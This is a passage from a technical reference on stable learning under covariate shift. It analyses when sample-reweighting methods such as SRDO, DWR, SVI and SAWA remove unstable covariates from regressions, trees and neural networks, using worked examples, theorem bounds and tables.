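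However, algorithms do not choose these distributions at random. SRDO keeps each covariate's training distribution, which can be close to symmetric. Suppose a blood measurement has a symmetric distribution, and a patient's risk rises by the same amount whether the measurement is a given distance above or below its average. The measurement's slope is then zero under SRDO's weights, even if the measurement is the most important variable in the data. If the symmetry is only approximate, the slope is small, and in a finite sample random error can give an unstable variable a larger estimated slope and so a higher rank.

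Xu and colleagues' simulations do not cover this problem. Their polynomial outcome contains the product S₁S₂S₃/4, but also a linear term for every stable variable, with coefficients between 1/3 and 1 in absolute value. When the weights make the variables independent with zero means, the product adds nothing to any coefficient, so S₁, S₂ and S₃ have nonzero coefficients only because of their linear terms.

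### The exact condition for a linear fit

Theorem 5.1 shows that independence is sufficient to remove V. A standard decomposition of least squares gives the exact condition. The derivation applies to weighted regression with an intercept, including the special case of equal weights.

Let L(S) be the best linear prediction of V from the stable variables under the weights, and let R = V − L(S) be what this prediction misses. R has mean zero and no weighted covariance with any member of S. The errors of the full regression of Y on S and V have mean zero and no weighted covariance with S or V, and therefore none with R. If b_V is V's coefficient in that regression, it follows that E_w[RY] = b_V E_w[RV]. The mean of Y given X is f(S), and E_w[RV] = E_w[R²], so

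b_V = E_w[R · f(S)] / E_w[R²].

With several unstable variables, a matrix inverse replaces the division. V therefore has a non-zero coefficient exactly when the part of V left over after a linear regression on S correlates with f(S).

For one particular f, it is enough that this single average is zero. An analyst who does not know f needs it to be zero for every f, which happens exactly when E_w[V|S] is a linear function of S:

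- If E_w[V|S] is linear, it must equal L(S), because no other prediction from S has a smaller squared error. R then averages zero at every value of S, and so does R · f(S).
- If the coefficient is zero for every f, it is zero for the choice f(S) = E_w[R|S]. The numerator is then the mean of E_w[R|S]², and a square averages zero only if it is zero throughout. Hence E_w[V|S] = L(S), which is linear.

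Independence makes E_w[V|S] a constant, which is a linear function of S with slope zero. But E_w[V|S] may also vary with S, provided it does so linearly.

A variation on the three-value example shows the difference. Let S take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, as before, but let the probability that V = 1 be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. The mean of V given S is then 0.1 + 0.2S. S and V have a correlation of 0.36, but ordinary regression without reweighting gives V a coefficient of zero for any Y that is a function of S, such as S² or e^S.

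### Linear outcomes and Gaussian covariates

If f is linear, V's coefficient is zero under any weights that depend on X alone, including equal weights. R is uncorrelated with S by construction, so it is also uncorrelated with any linear function of S. The model is correctly specified in this case, so reweighting has nothing to correct.

The coefficient is also zero without weights, whatever the form of f, if the covariates are jointly Gaussian, because the conditional means of a joint Gaussian distribution are linear. For example, let S and V be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and let Y = e^S. The linear model is badly wrong, but with unlimited data it gives S a coefficient of 1.65 and V a coefficient of zero.

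Reweighting Gaussian covariates for independence would gain nothing here and could cost a great deal. By this reference's calculation, the independence weights for two standard normal covariates with correlation ρ have an average square of

(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²)

when ρ is between −0.5 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5 or more in absolute value, the average square is infinite, which means that a few samples can dominate the regression.

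Correlation between covariates is therefore a poor guide to whether a linear regression will wrongly give V a non-zero coefficient. In the Gaussian example a correlation of 0.9 does no harm, while in the original three-value example V gets a coefficient of 5/9 even though its correlation with S is zero. An analyst who suspects that a covariate such as V is unstable could regress it on the others and check for curvature. With unlimited data, a linear regression gives V a non-zero coefficient only if that curvature is present.

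### Why zero covariance is not enough

In the exact condition, linear decorrelation makes the slope of L(S) zero but does not constrain the shape of E_w[V|S]. Zero covariance therefore guarantees a zero coefficient for every linear f, but ordinary regression already does this without weights.

In the original three-value example, equal weights already make DWR's covariance penalty zero. They also have an average square of 1, the smallest possible for weights with mean 1, whereas the independence weights have an average square of 1.5. A procedure that selects the most even weights with zero covariance therefore leaves the data unchanged, and V keeps its coefficient of 5/9. The joint version of DWR could still change the weights to reduce the prediction error, but nothing in its objective would direct them towards removing the remaining dependence.

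Linear decorrelation can even give V a nonzero coefficient when ordinary regression gives it zero. This happens in the variation with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 if we use the weights with the smallest average square that make the covariance zero and leave the means of S and V unchanged. These weights are all positive, ranging from 0.47 to 2.37. Under them, the probability that V = 1 is 0.26 when S is 0 or 2 and 0.37 when S is 1. The probability now peaks at S = 1 instead of rising linearly with S, and a weighted regression of S² on S and V gives V a coefficient of −0.12. The table compares the cases, with Y = S² throughout; all the figures are this reference's own calculations.

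| Data and weights | P(V = 1) at S = 0, 1, 2 | Covariance of S and V | Coefficient of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, equal weights | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Original example, independence weights | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation, equal weights | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Variation, linear decorrelation | 0.26, 0.37, 0.26 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Variation, independence weights | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

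### What Kuang and colleagues prove about DWR

The DWR paper proves that its weights remove covariances, but it doesn't prove that they remove V's coefficient. Kuang and colleagues' formula has two sources of bias, V's correlations with S and with g(S), and they treat the two differently.

Their Lemma 1 shows that, for a fixed number of covariates p, some weights bring the total squared covariance to zero as the sample grows. The lemma's example is a set of estimated independence weights. Exact independence weights would remove both sources of bias, but the only property of the example weights given in the lemma is that they remove the covariances, and many other weights do the same.

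The same paper uses two penalties to select one solution, with strength λ₃ for the average squared weight and λ₄ for the mean weight's departure from 1. By Theorem 1, the minimum is unique if the covariates are bounded, λ₃n is much larger than p² + λ₄, and p² is much larger than both λ₃ and λ₄, where n is the sample size. The three-value example shows that this unique solution can leave V's link to g(S) unchanged.

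Kuang and colleagues rely on experiments to show that weighting reduces the correlation between V and g(S). In their simulated data, one unstable variable correlates strongly with the omitted term before weighting and much less afterwards. This is probably due to how they generate the data. They are more likely to keep a sample when an unstable variable is close to f(S), which contains both a linear part and the omitted product. This selection links V to both parts at once, so weights that weaken the link to the linear part also weaken the link to the product. The three-value example has no linear link for the weights to weaken.

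Some bias remained in these 2020 results, even though the data were favourable. With ten covariates, the total absolute error in the coefficients of the unstable variables was 0.109 for 1,000 samples, 0.077 for 2,000 and 0.078 for 4,000, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary least squares. The error stopped falling between 2,000 and 4,000 samples, as one would expect if some nonlinear dependence remained, although the penalties on the weights and coefficients could also contribute. In 2025, Yu and colleagues described DWR as well suited to outcomes that are mainly linear in the covariates.

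### Decorrelating more functions of the covariates

Kuang and colleagues suggest choosing weights that also decorrelate polynomial functions of the covariates. If V has zero weighted covariance with S and with a set of functions h₁(S), …, h_k(S), then V's coefficient is zero for every f that is a linear combination of S and those functions. Decorrelating V from S is therefore enough when f is linear, and also decorrelating V from the squares and pairwise products of the variables in S is enough when f is quadratic.

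In the three-value example, it is enough to decorrelate V from S² as well as S. Every function on three points is a linear combination of a constant, S and S², so weights that remove both correlations make the weighted mean of V the same at all three values of S. Since V is binary, this makes V and S independent.

The number of functions grows quickly with the number of covariates. An analyst who has ten covariates and does not know which are unstable must decorrelate each one from functions of the other nine. Nine variables have 54 powers and products up to degree two, and 219 up to degree three. Xu and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that instead uses random Fourier features, which are cosine waves of the covariates with random frequencies. With enough of these features, zero covariance approximates independence, and the analyst does not have to choose a polynomial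 degree.

The products of different covariates matter as much as the powers. The infinitely many conditions behind DWR make every pair of covariates independent, but Proposition 1 requires mutual independence, which is stronger. An example made for this reference shows the difference. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Let V equal S₁S₂ in 90 per cent of samples and −S₁S₂ in the rest, and let Y = S₁S₂.

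Any two of the three covariates are independent, so every condition on pairs already holds with equal weights. Ordinary regression still gives V, the unstable variable, a coefficient of 0.8 and both stable variables a coefficient of zero, so the selection step would keep V and drop the other two. The regression's mean squared error is 0.36 in training and rises to 2.92 if V later agrees with S₁S₂ in only 10 per cent of samples.

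One choice of independence weights is 5/9 for samples where V = S₁S₂ and 5 for the others. These weights reduce V's coefficient to zero, as Theorem 5.1 requires, but the coefficients of S₁ and S₂ also stay at zero because both variables have a weighted mean of zero. The regression then predicts 0 for every sample, with an error of 1 before and after the shift. Some other independence weights do identify S₁ and S₂. If S₁ and S₂ each equal 1 with a weighted probability of 0.75, both have a weighted mean of 0.5 and get a slope of 0.5, while V's coefficient stays at zero.

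### Earlier work on reweighting covariates

Statisticians used linear conditional means to protect regressions against misspecification long before stable learning. Lindsey and Sheather (2010) describe Cook and Weisberg's 1994 graphical method for choosing a transformation of the outcome, which is based on results by Li and Duan from 1989. With more than one covariate, the method requires the mean of each covariate to be linear in each of the others. The example with S₁S₂ satisfies this pairwise condition. The exact condition for removing V is stricter because the mean of V must be linear in all the stable variables together.

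In another paper from 1994, Cook and Nachtsheim proposed to create suitable covariates by reweighting. Their target is an elliptically contoured distribution, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. The Gaussian distribution is the best-known example, and the conditional means of elliptical distributions are linear. Weisberg, in *dr.weights*, the documentation of a function in the statistical language R, outlines the procedure:

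1. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of the covariates, if necessary with a method that resists outliers.
2. Draw many random points from a normal distribution with that mean and a multiple of that covariance matrix.
3. For each point, find the closest row of the data and add one to its count.
4. Use each row's share of the total count as its weight.

Some rows may get a weight of zero, which the definition of a weighting function in stable learning does not allow.

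Cook and Nachtsheim's procedure makes the distribution of the covariates closer to elliptical but aims to preserve the correlations between them, which stable learning tries to remove. An elliptical distribution is enough to eliminate V's coefficient from a linear regression. If the covariates are already close to Gaussian but strongly correlated, making them elliptical also requires much less reweighting than making them independent.

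The procedure happens to produce independence weights in the original three-value example. S and V have zero covariance, so the two coordinates of each normal draw are independent. The six data points form a grid, so the closest value of S depends only on the first coordinate and the closest value of V depends only on the second. S and V are therefore independent after weighting, and V's coefficient is zero. Linear decorrelation leaves the coefficient at 5/9 because it only requires zero covariance, which S and V already have.

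## What the sample weights must achieve, and with how much data

Theorem 5.1 assumes exact independence weights and unlimited data. Whether such weights exist depends on the training distribution, and whether an algorithm can find them depends on the weighting functions it considers. The damage from imperfect weights depends on the sample size and the number of covariates.

### When independence weights exist

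Independence weights require positivity, since reweighting cannot create combinations of covariate values that never occur. If the covariates take finitely many values, positivity is also sufficient, because the product of the marginal probabilities divided by the joint probability is then a valid weight, positive and with mean 1.

An exact copy of a covariate S rules out even linear decorrelation. The weighted covariance of S with its copy is the weighted variance of S, which is zero only if all the weight falls on a single value of S.

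If V is a near-copy of S, positivity holds but the weights must be extreme. Suppose S and V each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 99 per cent of samples. The independence weights are then 0.505 for samples where they agree and 50 for the 1 per cent where they disagree, so that 1 per cent carries half the total weight.

Weights of zero, which the definition excludes, can sometimes restore independence where positivity fails. In the version of the three-value example where V is never 1 when S = 1, discarding every sample with S = 1 leaves only S = 0 and S = 2, and V equals 1 with probability 0.8 at both. S and V are then independent, and the regression gives V a coefficient of zero. But the fitted line is 2S, which is off by 1 at S = 1. Its mean squared error over all three values is 0.333, compared with 0.222 for the best line in S.

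Positivity is a property of the distribution that a finite sample rarely has. If two covariates are continuous, n samples contain n different values of each, but only n of the n² possible combinations occur. No positive weights can make the covariates exactly independent in such a sample. An algorithm can at best approximate the weighting function that would make them independent in the whole distribution. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* accordingly treats complete independence as almost impossible to reach with finite data.

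### Bounded weights with many covariates

In studies of a single treatment, overlap means that every kind of subject has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Strict overlap requires the probability of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines what strict overlap implies as the number of covariates p grows.

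Their main result limits how far the covariate means of the treated and untreated groups can differ. With equally large groups, η = 0.1, and p independent covariates with variance 1, the average difference can be at most 2.67/√p, or 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. The limit is weaker if the covariates are strongly correlated. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls strict overlap a strong requirement in observational studies with many covariates.

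SRDO has the same structure, with the artificial rows as one group and the real rows as the other. This comparison and the calculations from it are this reference's own. With equally many rows of each kind, a classifier probability between 1/11 and 10/11 corresponds to a weight between 0.1 and 10. The result about means has no force here, because SRDO's weights leave every covariate's mean unchanged. But D'Amour and colleagues also limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Between the training distribution and its independent version, this divergence measures the total dependence among the covariates. If every exact weight lies between 1/γ and γ, then

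total dependence = E[ln(1/w)] ≤ (γ − 1)/(γ + 1) · ln γ.

For γ = 10, the total can be at most 1.88, regardless of the number of covariates. The total is the sum of one term for each covariate, and each term measures how strongly that covariate depends on those before it. With 100 covariates, the average term can be at most 0.019, which is the dependence between two balanced ±1 variables with a correlation of 0.19.

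The exact weights can exceed the cap well before the total dependence reaches this limit. Suppose the data consist of several independent copies of the pair (S, V) from the three-value example. The weights of the pairs multiply, so the largest weight is 3 for one pair, 9 for two and 27 for three. A cap of 10 therefore excludes the exact weights once there are three pairs, or six covariates, although the limit on total dependence allows up to ten pairs. With ten pairs, the largest weight is 59,049, and it belongs to a combination so rare that no realistic sample would contain it.

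Having many covariates is harmless if most of them are independent of all the others, because the weights then depend only on the remaining few. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar point about treatments that depend on only a few covariates. But if the covariates are jointly Gaussian, any nonzero correlation makes the exact weights unbounded, even in two dimensions.

The number of covariates thus puts two assumptions in conflict. Measuring more covariates makes it more plausible that the data contain all the stable variables, as Kuang and colleagues assume, but it also tends to make each covariate more predictable from the rest, which pushes the weights towards extremes.

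An analyst can check for this with SRDO's own classifier. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can have accuracy above 1 − η. If SRDO's classifier distinguishes real from artificial rows with more than 91 per cent accuracy on new data, some exact weights must lie outside the range from 0.1 to 10. Another of their results shows that at 99 per cent accuracy, at most 11 per cent of the combined rows have exact weights inside that range, so discarding the rest would leave little data.

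### Weight capacity

An algorithm has enough weight capacity if the class of weighting functions it considers contains independence weights. Without enough capacity, more data will not help.

In the three-value example, no weights of the form a + bS + cV make S and V independent. In training, the odds that V = 1 are 4 to 1 when S is 0 or 2, and 1 to 4 when S = 1. Independence requires the weighted odds to be the same at every value of S, so the ratio of the weight for V = 1 to the weight for V = 0 must be 16 times as large at S = 1 as at the other two values. But for each value of V, a linear weight at S = 1 is halfway between the weights at S = 0 and S = 2, so if the ratio is the same at S = 0 and S = 2, it is also the same at S = 1.

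More generally, SRDO's target shows that the class must include functions of several covariates jointly. SRDO's exact weights do not change the distribution of any single covariate, so in the training data they are uncorrelated with every function of a single covariate. The sum of such functions that best approximates the weights in mean squared error is therefore the constant 1, and an analyst who fits such a sum gets equal weights however dependent the covariates are. In the three-value example, the class needs S²V or an equivalent term, because the weight for V = 1 relative to V = 0 must first rise and then fall with S.

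DWR goes to the other extreme and gives every sample its own free weight. Yu and colleagues consider a stricter version of DWR that requires all weighted means and all weighted covariances to be zero. Their Proposition 3.1 states that with p covariates, this problem has infinitely many solutions once

n > p(p + 1)/2 + 1,

if it has any. The threshold is 56 samples for 10 covariates and 5,051 for 100.

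The threshold comes from counting conditions. There are p conditions on the means, p(p − 1)/2 on the covariances and one that sets the average weight to 1. Since the means are zero, each covariance is the weighted mean of a product, so all the conditions are linear in the weights. If there are more weights than conditions, any solution with positive weights can be shifted slightly in some direction to give another.

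Suitable weights do not always exist. In the example from Peters, two covariates always have the same sign, so their product is always positive. No positive weights can give that product a mean of zero, even with a million samples.

Passing the threshold gives only linear decorrelation, not independence. In the three-value example with centred covariates, equal weights already meet every condition in the proposition, but V's coefficient remains 5/9.

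### The error bound for estimated weights

Theorem 5.3 of Xu and colleagues covers finite samples and imperfect weights. Let w be the weighting function the analyst wants and β_w the coefficients it would give with unlimited data. Let ŵ be the estimated weighting function and β̂ the coefficients it gives with n samples. The theorem limits the squared distance between β̂ and β_w, using these quantities:

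- d is the number of covariates, and B is the largest possible length of the vector X.
- C is the largest gap between E[Y|X] and the linear prediction with coefficients β_w.
- σ measures the spread of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian.
- Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[w(X)XXᵀ], and must be positive.
- ε is the root-mean-square weight error, so ε² = E[(w(X) − ŵ(X))²].
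- δ is an upper limit on the estimated weights.
- D stands for Λ − ε√E[‖X‖⁴], and must be positive.

The analyst also chooses a number t, which sets the confidence level. If n is at least 6δB²(ln d + t)/D, then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t),

‖β̂ − β_w‖² ≤ 4δσ²(d + 2√(td) + 2t)/(nD) + 8δB²C²(1 + ε)(1 + √(8t))²/(nD²) + 4ε²M/D²,

apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. M depends on w and the data distribution but not on n.

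The first term comes from noise in the outcome. The second comes from misspecification, because a linear fit to a curve depends on which samples the analyst draws. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The third comes from the weight error and does not contain n. More data reduce it only if they improve the weights, and the theorem gives no rate for that improvement.

The theorem applies to any weighting function that meets its conditions. If w is a set of independence weights with zero weighted means, β_w is zero for every unstable variable, so the bound also limits the size of the estimated coefficients on V.

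### A worked case with ten covariates

Suppose each of d covariates equals 1 or −1, and the exact weights make them independent with mean zero. They may be dependent in training. The vector X always has length √d, so B² = d and √E[‖X‖⁴] = d. The weighted covariance matrix is the identity, so Λ = 1. The condition that D be positive then becomes

ε < 1/d.

With ten covariates, the root-mean-square weight error must stay below 0.1, on weights that average 1.

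This is the most lenient case for standardized covariates under SRDO's exact weights, because these weights again give Λ = 1 and √E[‖X‖⁴] is at least E[‖X‖²] = d. The limit on ε is stricter when the length of X varies more.

Let d = 10, δ = 10, ε = 0.05 and t = 3. Then D is 0.5, and the theorem requires n to be at least 600 × (ln 10 + 3)/0.5, or about 6,400 samples. Its guarantee holds with probability at least 0.85. The table shows the three terms as calculated for this reference, without the remainder.

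| Source of error | n = 6,400 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.34σ² | 0.002σ² |
| Misspecification | 18C² | 0.12C² |
| Weight error | at least 4‖β_w‖² | at least 4‖β_w‖² |

The last row follows because M is at least d²‖β_w‖² here. Setting every coefficient to zero, without using the data, gives a squared error of exactly ‖β_w‖². Even with a million samples, the bound allows an error at least four times as large. The bound can fall below the all-zero error only if ε is below 1/(3d), or 0.033 for ten covariates. To reduce the weight term to one per cent of ‖β_w‖², ε must be below 0.005.

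Worst-case bounds are often loose, and actual errors may be far smaller. The theorem establishes that the coefficients converge to the right values if n grows and ε goes to zero, but not that the weights an algorithm learns from a realistic sample are good enough.

### What determines the weight error

Xu and colleagues point out that one method of estimating the weights, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), targets ε directly. Its loss equals half the mean squared weight error plus a constant, so minimizing it with unlimited data gives the closest approximation to the exact weights within the class of weighting functions. In their own experiments with SRDO, they instead trained a classifier with cross-entropy loss.

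They also note that DWR is less likely to satisfy the condition on ε, because it focuses on linear correlation. In the three-value example, DWR's penalties favour equal weights, which have an error of 0.71 relative to SRDO's exact weights and at least 0.54 relative to any other independence weights. Neither figure falls as the sample grows.

Xu and colleagues restrict SRDO's learned weights to between 1/γ and γ, trying values of 5, 10 and 20 for γ. A low γ keeps δ small and reduces the number of samples the theorem requires, but it adds weight error wherever the exact weight lies outside the range.

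Three independent copies of the three-value pair show how sharp this tradeoff can be. With standardized covariates, the theorem requires ε to be below 0.164. Even with the exact weights, capping them at 10 would create a weight error of 0.46, and the theorem would not apply. A cap of 20 reduces the error to 0.12, which is low enough, but the theorem then requires about 19,400 samples at t = 3. In practice the algorithm also has to estimate the weights, which adds error.

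Reweighting also increases variance, even when the weights are exact, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. In the three-value example, the effective sample size falls to two thirds of n. The theorem reflects this only roughly, through δ.

### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA), the method of Yu and colleagues, tries to reduce ε by running the same weighting algorithm K times from different random starting points and averaging the results. Their Proposition 3.3 splits the expected squared error of the averaged weights into three parts:

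squared bias + (variance of one run)/K + ((K − 1)/K) × (covariance between runs).

The bias is the gap between the desired weights and the algorithm's average output, so averaging several sets of weights cannot change it. If DWR's weights leave nonlinear dependence in place, the average of ten such sets does too.

Covariance between runs also limits how far averaging can reduce the error. All K runs use the same training data, so they share the error from that sample, and averaging removes only the error due to the random starting points. In the ten-covariate case, averaging K = 10 runs, as Yu and colleagues do, would reduce ε from 0.05 to 0.033 only if the starting points accounted for at least 62 per cent of a single run's squared error.

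Yu and colleagues state the decomposition for errors averaged over the test distribution, but their bound on the coefficients, Proposition 3.4, uses errors averaged over the training distribution. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because the same algebra works for any fixed distribution of X. Proposition 3.4 contains the same weight-error term as Theorem 5.3, so averaging improves the coefficients only to the extent that it reduces ε.

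The average of two valid sets of independence weights is not always valid. Suppose one set makes two plus-or-minus-1 covariates independent, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9, and another makes them independent, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1. Under the averaged weights, the covariates agree 82 per cent of the time and their correlation is 0.64.

Proposition 3.1 avoids this problem by requiring zero weighted means. All its conditions are then linear in the weights, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. But the averaged weights are only guaranteed to give zero covariances, even if both original sets of weights made the covariates fully independent.

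Every run of SRDO has the same target, the product of the training marginals. Proposition 3.2 states that the solutions form a convex set when SRDO uses the LSIF loss and weighting functions of the form a(X)ᵀθ + b(X), where a and b are fixed functions and the algorithm learns θ. Yu and colleagues call this class rich because a and b are arbitrary and θ can have many components. But the class also includes the linear weights θ₀ + θ₁S + θ₂V, so the proposition does not guarantee that the weighting functions have enough capacity.

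Within such a class, the loss is strictly convex in the sample weights, so all its exact minima give the training samples the same weights, and averaging them would change nothing. SAWA can help in practice because neural networks started from different points reach different imperfect solutions.

### Selecting variables with weak dependence

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (SVI) proposes a way to manage without full independence. Its Theorem 3.1 concerns the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The outcome is a linear function of S plus a bounded nonlinear term g(S) and noise, and every stable variable has a nonzero linear coefficient. According to the theorem, the lasso selects exactly the stable variables, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, if every entry of

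|Cov(V, S) Cov(S)⁻¹ sign(β_S)|

is below 1 by a fixed margin. Here sign(β_S) lists the signs of the stable variables' coefficients. The penalty must grow with n, but more slowly than n itself.

The condition follows from how the penalty works. Suppose the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus μ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

1. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of S, so part of their effect stays in the residual. At the solution, the residual's covariance with each selected variable is exactly μ times the sign of its coefficient.
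2. The shrinkage that produces these covariances is μ Cov(S)⁻¹ sign(β_S).
3. V correlates with S, so it also correlates with this leftover effect. If g(S) and the noise are uncorrelated with the covariates, V's covariance with the residual is μ times the expression in the theorem.
4. V enters the model only if this covariance exceeds μ in absolute value. If the expression is below 1, V stays out.

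Take two stable variables with variance 1 and positive coefficients, each with a correlation of c with V, which also has variance 1. If the stable variables have a correlation of r with each other, the condition is

2|c|/(1 + r) < 1.

A positive c must be below 0.5 if the stable variables are uncorrelated, and below 0.75 if r = 0.5. The correlation between the stable variables raises the limit in this case, and independence weights would remove that correlation. The correlation can also lower the limit. If one coefficient is negative, and V correlates positively with the first variable and equally strongly but negatively with the second, the condition becomes 2|c|/(1 − r) < 1, so c must be below 0.25 at r = 0.5.

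The theorem also assumes that g(S) is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model. The proof uses zero correlation between g(S) and S, but it also needs g(S) to be uncorrelated with V. The three-value example shows that this second requirement is essential. In that example, S and V have zero covariance, so the expression in the theorem is zero. The nonlinear term is the error of the best linear fit in S, so it is uncorrelated with S, but its covariance with V is 2/15. As n grows and the penalty per sample vanishes, the lasso coefficient on V approaches 5/9.

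If g(S) is uncorrelated with both S and V, the theorem's conclusion is plausible, but it follows mostly from that assumption. By the exact condition for a linear fit, ordinary least squares with unlimited data would already give V a coefficient of zero. In a finite sample, the lasso turns small random coefficients into exact zeros. Reweighting still has to remove the correlation between V and the omitted curve g(S).

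A penalty that does not vanish can remove V even when some of this link remains. In the three-value example, with the covariates in their original units, any μ of at least 2/15 removes V without reweighting. At μ = 2/15, the coefficient of S falls from 2 to 1.8. But V improves the fit in training, so validation on data from the same environment would favour a smaller penalty. A large penalty can also remove stable variables with weak effects.

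The SVI algorithm differs from the theorem in several ways. It applies its penalty to reweighted data, while the theorem weights all samples equally. It replaces the lasso with random gates that switch covariates on and off, and it penalizes the expected number switched on. When DWR supplies the weights, it also alternates between weighting and selection. After each round, it reduces the covariance penalty for pairs of covariates that both appear stable, so that later weights preserve more of the correlation within S. The SVI paper does not prove that this iteration converges and relies on experiments.

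## How the guarantee depends on the prediction model

Theorem 5.1 concerns linear regression. Analysts also use curves, trees and neural networks. Independence weights are unnecessary in some of these models and have no effect in others.

### Models that can represent the conditional mean

If the model can represent E[Y|X], there is no misspecification bias for the weights to correct. In the three-value example, with enough data, adding S² to the regression gives V a coefficient of zero under any positive weights, including equal ones. If Y contains noise, the weights affect only the random error in the coefficients.

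For this case, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that unweighted maximum likelihood is as good as any method, up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, which for normal noise is least squares. Its excess test error is at most a constant times

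Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · ln(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where d is the number of parameters. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices in training and test, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. The theorem needs a smooth model, a unique best fit and a large enough sample, but it does not need a bound on the density ratio between test and training.

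The table applies this comparison to the three-value example with noise variance σ². It shows how much estimating the coefficients adds to the squared error in large samples, in units of σ²/n. The shift changes the probabilities that V = 1 from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. All figures are this reference's own calculations.

| Covariates | Weights | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
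| S, S², V | Equal | 4 | 6.25 |
| S, S², V | Independence | 5 | 7.25 |
| S, S², V | Matched to the shifted distribution | 8.5 | 10.75 |
| S, S² | Equal | 3 | 3 |

Weights that exactly match the test distribution still do worse than equal weights. Leaving out V helps, but the analyst would have to know that V is unstable.

Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor while a weighted version converges to the best one. The same happens with the straight-line regression on S and V. Weights matched to the test distribution would give the coefficient that is best after the shift, −5/9, and reduce the error from 0.457 to 0.148. Independence weights reduce it only to 0.222 because they are chosen without knowledge of the test distribution. Ge and colleagues' optimality result for weighted estimation therefore does not apply to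 independence weights. The result also covers only specially constructed cases, and their error bound for weighting requires a bounded density ratio.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising the density ratio to a power as a compromise when the test distribution is known. A lower power corrects less of the shift but adds less variance. An analyst can do the same with independence weights. In the three-value example, taking their square root and rescaling them to average 1 reduces the average squared weight from 1.5 to 1.10. V's coefficient in the straight-line regression is then 0.30, about halfway between 0.56 and zero.

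Weights can still be necessary when the model is flexible. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters, but they cite a 2023 result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel regression, whose flexibility grows with the data. Under covariate shift, unweighted kernel regression can be suboptimal, and a version with truncated weights is optimal when the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment.

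### Averaging a predictor over V

The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses covariances and works only for linear regression. We give a short argument of our own that covers many other models.

1. Choose weights that make V independent of S. Take any predictor f(S, V), and let f̄(S) be its average over the weighted distribution of V, with S held fixed.
2. The mean of Y depends on S alone, and f − f̄ averages zero at every value of S. The weighted squared error therefore splits into two parts: E_w[(Y − f)²] = E_w[(Y − f̄)²] + E_w[(f − f̄)²].
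3. The last term is positive unless f already ignores V. If the model can represent f̄, the best predictor in the model must use S alone.

When V takes finitely many values, the model can represent f̄ if fixing V at any value in any of its predictors gives another predictor in the model, and if the model is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. If V is continuous, the model must also contain the limits of such averages.

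Linear regression with an intercept has both properties, as do polynomials up to a fixed degree and sums of arbitrary functions of single covariates. Fixing V in the term 5V/9 leaves a constant, which a model without an intercept may be unable to represent. This is why Xu and colleagues need zero means.

Step 1 requires independence. In the unweighted three-value example, the average of 5V/9 at a given S is 5/9 times the probability that V = 1. This probability is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 at the three values of S, so a straight-line model cannot represent the average.

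The argument shows that the model excludes V, but the model may still omit some stable variables. For example, if Y = X₁X₂ and the weights make X₁ and X₂ independent with mean zero, the best linear fit is zero and uses neither variable, even though Y depends on both.

### Neural networks of fixed size

The class of neural networks with a fixed number of hidden units usually has the first property, because fixing an input only changes the constant term in each unit. But the class is not convex, because the average of two networks with two hidden units each may need four units.

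When S and V are independent, a weaker result still holds. If a best network exists, some best network ignores V, though networks that use V may do equally well. This follows because the error of any network f(S, V) is the average, over the values of V, of the errors of the networks obtained by fixing V, so at least one of these does at least as well as f.

Here is an example made for this reference. S takes the values 0 to 4 with probabilities 4/12, 1/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 4/12, and the mean of Y at these values is 0, 1, −0.5, 1 and 0. V is a fair coin, independent of S. The network has two hidden units, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so its prediction as a function of S can jump at most twice.

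Such a network can reproduce only one of the two peaks. Predicting 1 at either S = 1 or S = 3, and 0 elsewhere, gives a mean squared error of 0.125, leaving aside noise, and no network of this size does better. But a network that predicts the peak at S = 1 when V = 0, and at S = 3 when V = 1, also has an error of 0.125. If V later becomes almost always 1 when S = 1 and almost always 0 when S = 3, this network misses both peaks and its error rises to about 0.208, while the error of the networks that ignore V stays at 0.125.

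Averaging the third network over V would reduce the error to 0.083, but the result has two half-height peaks and needs four hidden units. In practice, gradient descent may also stop at a network that is not the best of its size.

### Decision trees and random forests

Decision trees with a limited number of splits are not convex either, but the way they grow provides some protection against splitting on V. A regression tree divides the data on one covariate at a time, using the split that most reduces the squared error. Each group it creates is defined by a separate range for each covariate, so if V and S are independent in the weighted data, they remain independent inside every group. Splitting on V then leaves the same mean outcome on both sides and does not reduce the error. With exact weights and unlimited data, a tree therefore never splits on V when splitting on another covariate would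 reduce the error.

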